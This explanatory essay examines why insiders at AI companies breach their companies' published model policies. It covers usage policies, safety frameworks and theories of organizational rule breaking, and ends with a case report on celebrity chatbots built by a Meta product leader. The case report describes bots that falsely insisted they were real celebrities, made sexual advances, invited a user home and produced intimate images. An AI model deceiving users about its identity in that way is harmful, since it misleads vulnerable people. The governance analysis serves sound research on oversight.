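# Why staff at AI companies break their own companies' published model policies

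## What the published policies are and what counts as breaking them

Model policies are the rules that AI companies publish about their own products. Some limit what customers may do with a chatbot or an image generator. Others describe how a model should behave, or list the tests and safeguards that a new model needs before the public can use it. Most began as voluntary promises, though laws such as California's SB 53 now require the largest developers to publish some of them.

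The people who write, apply and enforce model policies work for the companies those policies are supposed to restrain, and they sometimes break the policies themselves. For example, an employee publishes a kind of chatbot that customers are not allowed to build, or an executive approves a launch before the promised tests are complete. Here, an insider is anyone who works for the company, from an engineer to the chief executive, and a breach is an act or release that the policy in force at the time did not allow. Explaining why insiders commit breaches requires knowing which rules exist, who must follow them and who decides what they mean.

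### The kinds of rule

A usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with a company's AI products. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November 2026 bans using another person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity", and separately bans impersonation. OpenAI monitors for violations, and users who break the rules can lose access but can appeal. The company may grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case, after weighing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The list changes often, so whether an act breaks the policy can depend on when it happened. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tweet generators, a rule that does not appear in the current list.

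Internal content standards turn broad policy into working instructions for the people who build and train a model. Companies do not normally publish them, so strictly they are not model policies, but staff may follow them more closely than the public policies. In August 2025, Reuters reviewed Meta's version, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters account in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. One clause read, "It is acceptable to describe a child in terms that evidence their attractiveness". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children and called them "inconsistent with our policies". A contractor who had followed the standards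 exactly would therefore have built something that, according to Meta, its policies prohibited.

A published specification of model behaviour describes how a company wants its models to respond. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with several goals, one of which is to "prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others". Its core is a chain of command, which sets the order of priority when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It also contains safety rules that users and developers cannot override, and defaults, such as those on tone, that they can change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

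OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour and never covers every situation, so a chatbot reply that departs from the Spec does not by itself show that anyone at OpenAI broke a rule. A few passages bind staff directly. For instance, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions placed ahead of a user's conversation) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. An employee who wrote such a message would break the policy whether or not the model obeyed it.

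The fourth kind, the safety framework, sets out the safeguards a company must have in place if tests show that its models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since followed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Systems that reach the "High" threshold in one of these areas "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

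A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, applies OpenAI's framework and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Anthropic gives more of the work to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this officer approves the relevant releases, makes judgment calls about what the policy means and receives reports that someone has broken it. Staff can also report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. The board approves changes to the policy's text.

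### From idea to release

OpenAI has described its process in enough detail to show how a product moves through it and where an insider can depart from it.

When a project is first proposed, someone has to ask which policies apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some changes to existing products, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but only those that reach it, and a team that calls a substantial new feature a minor update may never raise the question.

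During the build, engineers train the model, write its system messages and apply the content standards. They have good reasons to work with less restricted versions than the public gets. OpenAI, for example, calls for capability tests on a variant that almost never refuses, because refusals hide what a model can do. The testing exemption also arises at this stage. It is the claim, written or not, that a rule does not apply to work done as a test. This claim is often reasonable while a prototype stays on company machines, but it is harder to defend once people outside the company can talk to the model.

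Review begins with a Capabilities Report, which the advisory group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. A Safeguards Report then describes how the model could cause severe harm and how well the planned protections work. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. Much of this process depends on judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that the coding model passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity but said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category.

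An insider can break the rules at this stage by skipping a test, running it late or leaving a known weakness out of a report. Overruling the reviewers doesn't break the rules, because the framework allows OpenAI's leadership to reject their advice, or to decide without it, since the reviewers have no power to "filibuster". Leadership may also accept whatever risk remains. The people best placed to breach the safeguards rule therefore also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and an outsider will struggle to tell a breach from a bad decision that the framework permits.

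A product or change should pass a check, called a release gate, before it reaches users. Insiders can bypass the gate by publishing through the tool that ordinary customers use, editing a live system message, or letting a limited trial grow until it amounts to a launch.

After releasing a model, the company monitors for safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, lists automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints, and notice from regulators or the press among the ways to detect them. Staff who break policy at this stage tend to do so by failing to act, for example by leaving a prohibited product online after a warning or not looking into a colleague's report.

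### Five situations that look alike

A gap between a company's promises and its products can have several causes, though news coverage tends to describe any such gap as a broken rule. A company that sells an app for spoken greetings might have a usage policy that forbids anyone from cloning a living person's voice without that person's written consent.

The most obvious kind of breach is one person acting against a clear rule. For example, an engineer might clone a famous actor's voice and add it to the public app without telling anyone.

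*Managers approve a deviation.* The engineer tells the head of product that the actor has not signed, and the head of product decides to launch on Monday and collect the signature afterwards. The company has still breached its policy, but the breach is an approved deviation because people with authority knew of it and allowed it. It would not be a breach if the policy let the head of product waive consent, so it matters whether the text provides for an exception.

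*People dispute what the rule means.* The engineer hires an impressionist and trains the model on the impression. The engineer says the app contains only the impressionist's voice, while the policy team says listeners will hear the actor. Whether this is a breach depends on who has the authority to interpret the word "clone". Real disputes can be more technical. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had also replaced some of the specified test tasks, which on one reading required a formal change to the policy. Anthropic listed both as failures to meet the full letter of its requirements and blamed ambiguous wording in each case. Its new text clarified the interval and lengthened it to six months.

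*The rule itself permits the harm.* Suppose the voice policy has a written exception for parody. The engineer labels the cloned actor a parody, and the clone flirts with lonely users. The label doesn't help the actor, but nobody has broken the policy. Global News reported a similar exception in Meta's content standards, which banned hate speech but allowed the assistant to write statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics. Meta's exception for celebrity chatbots covered only some of the bots. The company prohibited "direct impersonation" but accepted bots labeled as parody, and some had no label, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

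*The company changes the rule before launch.* A week before launch, the greetings company deletes the word "written" from its policy, and the engineer relies on a friendly remark the actor once made at a party. The release complies with the policy in force that day.

Both of the leading safety frameworks have changed in ways that raise this last issue. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said before April 2025 that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The April 2025 version of its framework has no medium level because, OpenAI explained, the level had played no operational part in its work. The company also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without them. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk. Experts were divided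 over the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In the 2026 text, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. That may be right, but a release that would have breached the 2023 text can comply with the 2026 one, so a count of breaches alone would miss the change. A rewrite followed by a release also doesn't prove that the company changed the rule to allow the release, which would take evidence about motive.

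### Why insiders differ from outside users

A customer and an employee can make the same forbidden chatbot, and a policy aimed at the first may do little about the second.

Customers get the finished product with its filters on, while insiders may be able to change the model, its system message or the filters themselves. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic identifies internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces" as a problem. Usage policies also forbid some things that staff do as part of their jobs. OpenAI bars its users from "unsolicited safety testing" and from circumventing its safeguards, but a company's own testers routinely do much the same things. An insider's violation may therefore look identical to authorized work.

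Insiders also know how enforcement works in practice, while outsiders have to guess whether anyone will notice a violation. Someone who works on the product may know what each filter catches, how long complaints wait for review and which rules nobody has enforced for months. Meta's spokesman admitted to Reuters that the company had inconsistently enforced its ban on sexual roleplay with minors. The staff who handled those cases presumably knew this well before the public did.

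Customers who want an exception must apply for one, whereas some insiders have the authority to grant it, interpret the rule so that they don't need one, or propose new wording. The consequences of a violation also differ. OpenAI tells users that they may lose access, but for substantiated violations of its safety framework it promises only the vaguer "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

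Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, developers adopt an internal usage policy with controls strong enough to stop employees from getting around it, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic loosened one of its security standards by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

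### Four explanations, and the evidence for them

People who explain breaches by insiders usually cite one of four causes, each with a counterpart in research on organizations. The first is incentives, where the company rewards launches and growth more than compliance, so staff treat safety steps as delay. The second is ambiguous rules, which allow people to read a policy, sincerely or conveniently, as permitting what they already want to do. The third is carve-outs, such as exceptions for parody or testing, which staff can use to give a respectable description to work that the rule would otherwise stop. The fourth is weak enforcement, where staff expect that nobody will notice a breach or that nothing will happen if somebody does. A single case can involve all four, and a company spokesman, a former employee and a regulator will each have reasons to prefer a different one.

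The kind of evidence behind an explanation limits what it can establish. A news report can establish that an employee built a particular chatbot and that the company later called it a test, but not how many colleagues did the same unreported, or whether clearer wording would have stopped any of them. Policy documents record what a company promised, but reveal little about what staff did in the rush before a launch. Interviews and surveys provide better evidence of motives, but only of those that staff recognize and will admit to. An experiment can isolate a cause, for instance by giving some participants a vague rule and others a precise one, but the participants are seldom AI engineers and have little at stake. Field tests of workplace controls involve real stakes, but they were done in other industries.

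Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is case reports, and most of the evidence about causes comes from other industries. People who claim that a particular control would reduce breaches at an AI company usually combine the two and assume that AI engineers under deadline behave much like the people studied in those industries.

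## What research on organizations predicts

Sociologists and economists were studying why people break rules long before AI companies published model policies. Robert Merton wrote about crime in American cities in 1938, and later theorists drew on juvenile delinquents, schools, hospitals and NASA. None of them was writing about AI developers, but their theories are still useful because they make different predictions about what an investigator will find in the files after a breach.

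### Deliberate rule breaking and its motives

*Rule Breaking in Organizations* (Gill, 2025) reviews 254 publications from across the social sciences. Gill defines rule breaking as the "intentional violation of an explicit organizational rule", which is narrower than a breach. The definition excludes accidents, so an engineer who honestly misreads a policy has committed a breach but hasn't broken a rule in Gill's sense. It also excludes rules that nobody enforces, which the sociologist Alvin Gouldner called "mock rules". The second exclusion matters because weak enforcement is one of the disputed explanations for breaches at AI companies, and most of the research Gill covers concerns rules that somebody was at least trying to uphold.

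Gill sorts explanations into four types, based on whether people break the rule for themselves or for others and whether the impulse comes from them or from the people around them. At the greetings company, whose policy forbids cloning a living person's voice without written consent, an engineer who clones an actor's voice to win a promotion is self-interested. One who does it to help a colleague meet a deadline is pro-social. A new hire who does it because the whole team does, and the team benefits, is what Gill calls "corrupted". An "edified" employee has learned from colleagues to put the welfare of outsiders above the rule, like an engineer who breaks a confidentiality rule to warn the actor.

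Motives are often mixed, and people may label the same violation differently. Managers tend to assume selfish motives and respond with punishment, which Gill thinks is often the wrong response. Punishing an engineer whose whole team works the same way doesn't change the team's habits, and a well-meant violation may be a sign that the rule is bad. Still, one study in the review found that supervisors and coworkers both gave lower performance ratings to employees who broke rules for pro-social reasons.

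### The deterrence formula

The standard account of self-interested rule breaking comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh benefits and costs like anyone else. In its simplest form, a person breaks a rule when

G > p × S

where G is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance of detection and S is the penalty. Detection has to lead to punishment for this to work, so p is really the chance of both.

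Suppose the head of product at the greetings company will earn a $40,000 bonus for launching on Monday, and would lose it by waiting for the actor's signature. There is a 5% chance that someone notices the missing signature and issues a reprimand, which would cost the head of product $10,000 in future pay. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $10,000, or $500, against a gain of $40,000.

Doubling the penalty raises its expected cost to only $1,000. Better monitoring isn't enough either, because even certain detection would cost the head of product just $10,000. If the penalty were dismissal, a $200,000 loss, the company would still need to catch more than 20% of such breaches. At the original 5% detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed $800,000. A rare, mild sanction fails because its expected cost is a small penalty multiplied by a small chance of being caught. The company would do better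 to pay the bonus only once the signature is on file, because the breach would then gain nothing and even a $500 expected penalty would be enough to deter it.

The formula is a good guide to what a calculating person would do, but people act on the risk they perceive, and Gill cites criminologists who doubt that this closely tracks the real risk. In one study he describes, people with social ties to a severely punished offender were less likely to break rules themselves. A company that disciplines staff in secret may therefore do little to deter others. The chance of punishment also falls to almost nothing in an approved deviation, because the managers who would impose the penalty have agreed to the breach.

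The inequality also omits conscience, although Becker's fuller account included shame and other psychological burdens. Adding a term C for these gives G > p × S + C. If the head of product would rather give up $45,000 than feel bad about using the voice, the company doesn't need monitoring to deter them.

People may also break rules without weighing the costs and benefits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), reviewed the evidence that people do weigh them and found it thin. One researcher examined 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies and found careful weighing in only two. Surveys that asked managers about imaginary offenses found some deterrent effect in some situations. Vaughan objects that those surveys told people the act was a violation and spelled out the costs, which seldom happens at work. She is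 right, but interviews can understate how much people calculate, because a manager who weighed the odds of getting caught has good reason not to admit it.

### Goals that people cannot reach within the rules

The formula doesn't explain why people value the gain. Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, tried to explain why some gains come to matter so much that people break the rules to get them. He argued against the view that crime comes from biological impulses that society has failed to restrain.

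Merton separates the goals that a culture teaches people to want from the means it allows them to use. In a stable group, people get satisfaction both from winning and from playing properly. When the group comes to admire only winning, people start to use whatever means work best. His examples include football players who secretly slug the other team's star, and alumni who covertly pay "students" recruited for their athletic talent. Merton treats the secrecy as important evidence that these people know the rules well, even though the rules have lost their emotional hold.

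He lists five ways in which people respond:

- Conformity accepts both the goal and the permitted means, and is the most common response in any society.
- Innovation keeps the goal and drops the permitted means. Merton's term covers fraud and theft as well as cleverness.
- Ritualism gives up on the goal but keeps to the procedure.
- Retreatism abandons both.
- Rebellion tries to replace both with new ones.

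Innovation is the response that leads staff to breach policy. Ritualism does not, but it should still worry a safety team, because staff can run every required test after they have stopped asking whether the model is safe.

Merton argued that a strong desire for success causes widespread rule breaking only when society holds out the same success to everyone while closing the approved routes to many of them. He used this to explain why poverty was more closely linked to crime in the United States than in southeastern Europe, where he thought people were poor but did not all share the same ambition. Merton was writing about Chicago slums, whereas engineers at AI companies are well paid. The closest equivalent for them is a launch date that everyone must meet and a testing schedule too long to finish before it. If strain is the cause, breaches should be common in teams with impossible timetables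 and rare in teams with time to spare.

Merton does not explain why people under pressure break one rule and keep another. Lehman and Ramanujam (2009), in *Selectivity in Organizational Rule Violations*, address that question for whole organizations. They propose that an organization becomes more likely to violate rules when its performance falls below the level it aspires to. Managers then search for ways to close the gap, and some violations look less risky to them than others. Which violation they choose depends on how well the organization's structure hides it, how closely it is tied to the result they want, and features of the rule, such as how strictly it is enforced.

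Suppose the greetings company has fallen behind a rival. It has a consent rule that nobody checks and a payment-security rule that an outside auditor checks every quarter. Breaking the consent rule would give the app a famous voice by Monday, while breaking the payment rule would save a little engineering time. Lehman and Ramanujam's proposal implies that the company will break the consent rule first. This prediction is easier to disprove than Merton's, because breaches spread evenly over strictly and loosely enforced rules, or over good and bad quarters, would be evidence against it.

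### Excuses that come before the act

People who break a rule under pressure still have to live with having done so. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) asked how teenage delinquents manage this. They argued that many delinquents felt guilt or shame, admired honest people and had firm views about whom it was acceptable to rob. They thought this didn't fit the prevailing theory that delinquents belonged to a subculture in which crime was right. They conceded that much of the evidence on guilt came from clinical work and the impressions of people who dealt with young offenders.

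Their solution starts from the idea that most rules have exceptions. The rule against killing does not cover enemy soldiers in battle, and criminal law accepts defenses such as necessity and self-defense. Sykes and Matza call social rules "qualified guides for action". They argue that delinquents stretch the list of exceptions further than the law does, which lets them keep believing in a rule while thinking it does not apply this time. Having the excuse before the act makes the act possible, so in the formula the excuse lowers C.

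Sykes and Matza describe five such excuses. The examples from the greetings company are invented:

- Denial of responsibility: "They gave me until Monday, so I had no choice."
- Denial of injury: "It's only a test, and nobody will think it's really him."
- Denial of the victim: "He's made a fortune out of publicity, so he can hardly complain about this."
- Condemnation of the condemners: "The policy team waves through whatever the founders want."
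- Appeal to higher loyalties: "I did it for the team."

Carve-outs fit this theory closely. A delinquent has to invent an exception, but an engineer can cite a parody clause or testing exemption that colleagues already accept. The theory therefore implies that a company can reduce breaches by ruling out excuses in advance, for instance by stating in the policy that no product open to the public counts as a test.

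The idea of neutralization is easy to overuse. When a spokesman describes a chatbot as a test after a reporter calls, its maker may have believed that all along, or the spokesman may have just thought of it. Only evidence from before the launch, such as messages within the team, can distinguish a neutralization from a public relations line. Sykes and Matza described research on the question as "scattered and fragmentary", and experiments on ready excuses came later.

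Ambiguous wording makes such excuses easier, but it can also lead people to break a policy by mistake. Vaughan notes that some managers violate laws because they misunderstand them. Gill reports studies in which specific rules deterred rule breaking while vague ones encouraged it. To tell confusion from excuse-making, an investigator can check whether a person's misreadings always permit what they wanted to do. Someone who is honestly confused will sometimes also think the policy forbids things it allows.

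### Rules adopted for outsiders

In the explanations so far, the company wants its staff to follow the rules but fails to make them. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) describes organizations that have reasons not to check too closely whether staff follow the rules. Meyer and Rowan were thinking of schools and hospitals, whose results are hard for outsiders to judge.

Such organizations depend on outside approval, so they adopt the departments, procedures and policies that a respectable organization is expected to have. These bring legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival whether or not they improve the work. But in particular cases, following the general rules to the letter would interfere with the work, and strict inspection would then record every place where practice departs from policy. Managers avoid this by inspecting lightly, keeping goals vague and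 leaving the details to trusted professionals. Meyer and Rowan call the result decoupling, in which the formal structure stays visibly in place while daily work departs from it.

Decoupling, where an organization's practice departs from its formal policies, can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan think decoupled organizations depend on good faith, with staff who believe in the institution and work hard to make things come out right. They take no position on whether decoupling is harmful overall. Their article sets out propositions for others to test, so it is more a source of hypotheses about AI companies than evidence about them.

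A safety framework looks like a promising candidate for decoupling, because governments, customers and prospective employees want to see one and few of them can judge whether a model is safe. But a company can adopt a policy partly for its reputation and still follow it. Decoupling requires managers to avoid learning whether staff comply. An understaffed enforcement team that asks for more people and reports what it finds is evidence of weak enforcement, but not of decoupling. A company that publishes a rule and gives nobody the job of checking compliance fits the definition much better.

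### How deviance became normal at NASA

Becker's offenders and Merton's football players know they are breaking a rule. Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, which came from her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, applies to people who have come to see departures from a rule as normal.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the NASA contractor Morton Thiokol recommended against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, because they feared that the freezing weather forecast would stop the O-ring seals in its booster rockets from working. NASA managers disputed their analysis, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

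The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster pointed to production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up. Vaughan later recalled that this suggested "amorally calculating managers" were to blame. An amoral calculator is an executive who breaks the law whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain, as the deterrence formula assumes. Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. But after studying interviews, hearing transcripts and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, she concluded that the managers' supposed violations had followed NASA's rules and that the disaster was "mistake, not misconduct".

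Her account goes back to 1977. The engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters, but they found some after certain flights. Each time, they treated the damage as a sign of increased risk, investigated, and fixed what looked like a local cause. They then classed the risk as acceptable, and the next few flights were often fine. When new damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted, and so came to accept a little more. The shuttle was a new, reusable design and everybody expected some wear, so no single flight seemed like the moment to stop.

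Two features of the organization kept the process going. Vaughan calls one the culture of production, a mixture of concern for the schedule, faith in numbers and respect for procedure. Delay was expensive, and engineers who had completed every required step felt sure that their conclusion was sound. The other was structural secrecy, in which the way work is divided hides problems without anyone concealing them. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and although senior reviewers questioned the booster team aggressively, they could question only the analysis it gave them.

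Both features affected the discussion on the last night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them. In a culture where people expected numbers, a worried expert's intuition counted for little. The data existed, but nobody plotted booster damage against temperature for all the launches until after the disaster, when two investigators who were not engineers did so and found a clear relationship. Thiokol's staff also muted the telephone line while they reconsidered. When they came back and recommended launching, the people at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected.

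Vaughan argues that the engineers in the *Challenger* case came to consider more damage acceptable, without anyone breaking a rule. The same could happen under a safety framework that requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A review group could sign every form and follow the text while accepting slightly weaker safeguards for each new model.

Vaughan argues that the process can also make real violations easier. She points to executives in the electrical equipment industry who knew that price fixing was illegal but saw it as normal business. Her evidence for this is weaker than her evidence on NASA, because she is reinterpreting other people's case studies.

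Unlike amoral calculators, people who have normalized a deviation don't think they are doing anything wrong, so the threat of penalties cannot deter them. Vaughan still wants people held responsible for harm, but she warns that a manager's replacement will face the same schedule and reports. Normalization also differs from neutralization, in which people prepare an excuse because they recognize that their conduct needs one. People who have normalized a deviation record it in ordinary paperwork, where an investigator can find it.

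### Drift inside AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies building the most advanced models. They compare these companies with NASA before *Challenger*, the nuclear industry before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in the earlier disasters and argue that all four are now present in AI development.

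Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. It shifts the burden of proof, so people who want to delay a release must show that it is dangerous. False assurance from prior success occurs when a model passes its tests and causes no visible catastrophe, and its makers take this as evidence that the model is safe and the tests work. Structural secrecy separates safety researchers from the leaders who decide on releases. Finally, independent oversight erodes, or never develops, when companies write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose employees carried out much of the safety certification that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

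The comparison is plausible, but it draws only on disasters. It leaves out companies that faced the same pressures and had no accident, so it cannot show how often drift ends badly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and a deeper problem. Safety researchers have resigned in public and companies have rewritten their frameworks, but both would also fit organizations that are honestly learning under difficult conditions. "Consistency is not proof", they write. They also acknowledge that people in AI safety are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

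A proposed test could show whether companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal. Researchers would collect successive versions of companies' safety policies, code each change as looser or stricter, and compare the dates with those of rivals' launches and of safety incidents. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become better specified or stronger. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events, the language should grow more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched. OpenAI's policy has such a clause, which lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's release.

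The test is worth running on the actual revisions, but the results will be harder to interpret than they might seem. A rival's launch often brings new safety information with it, so both explanations can predict a change in the same week. A company can also loosen a strict rule for good reason, after learning that it protected nobody. And because the test covers only the text, it would miss drift like that of Vaughan's engineers, which went on for years while they followed the rules. Researchers could at least reduce bias from their own expectations by having people who don't know what else happened that month code the revisions.

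Drift can happen even when everyone follows the rules, so Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone will stop it. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch, and to have the power to halt a release. Every new model would need its own evidence of safety, and managers would have to answer objections in writing. They also recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reporting and evaluators who are not funded by the developers.

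### Telling the explanations apart

Some of these explanations predict the same evidence. A missed deadline, for example, fits both strain and normalization. The most useful evidence is therefore evidence that one explanation predicts and another rules out. The table gives weak enforcement two rows because staff who calculate that nobody will catch them require different controls from managers who prefer not to look. Normalization has its own row because several of the other causes can contribute to it at once.

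| Explanation | Traces an investigator should find | What would count against it | Control it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives (Merton; Lehman and Ramanujam) | Breaches cluster before deadlines and after missed targets, and involve rules that slow the launch | Teams with time to spare break the same rules just as often | Schedules that leave room for the tests; no bonus for a launch that skipped them |
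| Ambiguous rules | Colleagues with nothing at stake read the same clause differently; some are stricter than the policy requires | The insider had already received a clear answer, or changed readings when the launch needed it | Precise wording, and a named person who settles doubtful cases quickly |
| Carve-outs (Sykes and Matza) | Messages from before the act contain the excuse; staff add a "parody" or "test" label to work that is otherwise forbidden | The excuse first appears after a complaint, or breaches are as common where no exception exists | Narrow exceptions with an end date, and approval from outside the team |
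| Weak enforcement: staff calculate (Becker) | Staff know that punishment is rare and hide what they do; breaches fall after a colleague's punishment becomes known | Staff act openly, or breaches continue after checks and penalties increase | More frequent checks, and penalties that outweigh the gain |
| Weak enforcement: managers avoid looking (Meyer and Rowan) | The published rule has no owner, budget or compliance records inside the company | Managers inspect regularly and stop releases because of what they find | Checks built into the release process, and inspection by outsiders |
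| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan; Barkett and colleagues) | A series of openly recorded approvals, each relying on the one before | Concealment, a single sudden departure, or reviewers who return to the original standard | New safety evidence for every release, and independent reviewers who can halt it |

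## Case report: the celebrity chatbots built by a Meta product leader

On 29 August 2025, Reuters reported that dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were posing as celebrities without their permission. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, according to the Reuters investigation, which KSL carried.

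Reporters talked to the bots for several weeks and questioned the company, so the bots' behavior is well documented. Much less is known about why an employee made some of them, and she declined to comment when Reuters phoned her. Reuters was looking for bots that misbehaved, so its findings can't show how often Meta's staff publish such bots.

### What the product leader built

Two of her bots, labeled "parody", played the singer Taylor Swift, and another played the British racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Her fictional characters included a dominatrix, a character named "Brother's Hot Best Friend", and "Lisa @ The Library", who was keen on kissing and the erotic novel *50 Shades of Grey*. Her "Roman Empire Simulator" offered users the role of an 18-year-old peasant girl sold into sex slavery.

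Reuters tested celebrity bots, most of which the product leader had not made. The bots often insisted that they were the real people, routinely made sexual advances and often suggested meeting. When the tester asked the adult characters for intimate pictures, they produced photorealistic images of the celebrities in bathtubs or lingerie. The product leader's Swift bots flirted heavily and invited the tester to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus. After learning that he was single, one asked, "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?" Reuters did not report that her bots produced any of the intimate images.

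Her bots displayed figures showing that users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. That total covers all her characters, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of it came from the Swift bot. It also counts interactions rather than people. If an interaction is one message and a typical chat runs to 100 messages, 10 million interactions would be about 100,000 chats, so even on this cautious guess her bots had a large public audience.

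Meta removed her bots soon after Reuters began testing them in August. Shortly before Reuters published its article, Meta also deleted about a dozen of the celebrity bots, some with parody labels and some without. Meta spokesman Andy Stone declined to comment on the removals.

### Which rules the bots broke

Stone described two rules to Reuters. The first prohibits "direct impersonation", although Meta accepts a celebrity character that it has labeled as a parody. The second allows Meta's tools to generate images of public figures but prohibits "nude, intimate or sexually suggestive imagery". As he described them, neither rule covers a bot that flirts with an adult in text.

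The public rules for AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots, had been stricter. When the tool launched in 2024, users could make AI versions only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. In early 2025, Futurism reported that the policy barred characters based on living people or on anyone who had died within the past 100 years.

NBC News found many characters that broke those rules. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler* describes one named "Taylor Swif", with a picture of a brunette playing the guitar. Meta removed the characters NBC had pointed out and said they violated its policies, but others resembling the same people stayed up.

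If that policy still applied in August, and applied to staff, the product leader's Swift bots broke it regardless of how they were labeled. But Meta may have relaxed the rule by then, or may have had a parody exception in an internal document all along. Stone may also have been describing what reviewers did in practice. The public evidence doesn't show which of these is true. The table applies the rules as Stone stated them and notes what could change the answer.

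| Bot | Result under the rules Stone described | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The product leader's two Swift bots | Met the parody carve-out | AI Studio's ban on living people, if it still applied |
| Her Lewis Hamilton bot | Unclear, because Reuters did not say whether it had a label | A label would bring it within the carve-out |
| Her invented characters, such as the dominatrix | Did not break the impersonation rule | Any separate Meta rule on sexual roleplay with adults |
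| Celebrity bots with no label that claimed to be the real person | Breached the ban on direct impersonation | Little, unless "direct" has a special meaning inside Meta |
| Labeled celebrity bots that produced lingerie pictures | Fell between: the character met the carve-out, but the pictures broke the image rule | Nothing, since Stone said Meta's tools should not have made the pictures |
| A user's bot of Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, which produced a shirtless picture | The picture should not have existed, according to Stone | Nothing for the picture; the status of the character itself is unclear |

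The makers of these bots may not have been responsible for the pictures. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a guide for people building characters, lists image generation among the abilities every character has by default. Someone could therefore publish a flirty celebrity chatbot without considering pictures, and Meta's model would still generate them on request. Stone blamed the lingerie pictures on the company's failure to enforce its own policies. That fairly describes a filter that didn't work, but it doesn't explain why an employee published a Taylor Swift chatbot that invited strangers home.

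### What a parody label can and cannot do

A label can tell users before the chat starts that the character is not the star, but it doesn't change what the bot says. According to the handbook, makers in AI Studio enter a character's name and tagline separately from the instructions that shape its behavior, so adding "parody" to the name would leave those instructions unchanged. To stop a Swift bot from claiming to be Swift, the maker would have to write an instruction forbidding it. The handbook gives a template for telling a character to refuse a topic.

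When a labeled bot insists that it is the real person, the user has to decide whether to believe the bot or the label. The label is short and impersonal, while the bot repeats its claim in answer to the user's own questions and adds details such as a house in Nashville. Most adults will probably believe the label, but it does little to protect those who don't, who are the people most at risk.

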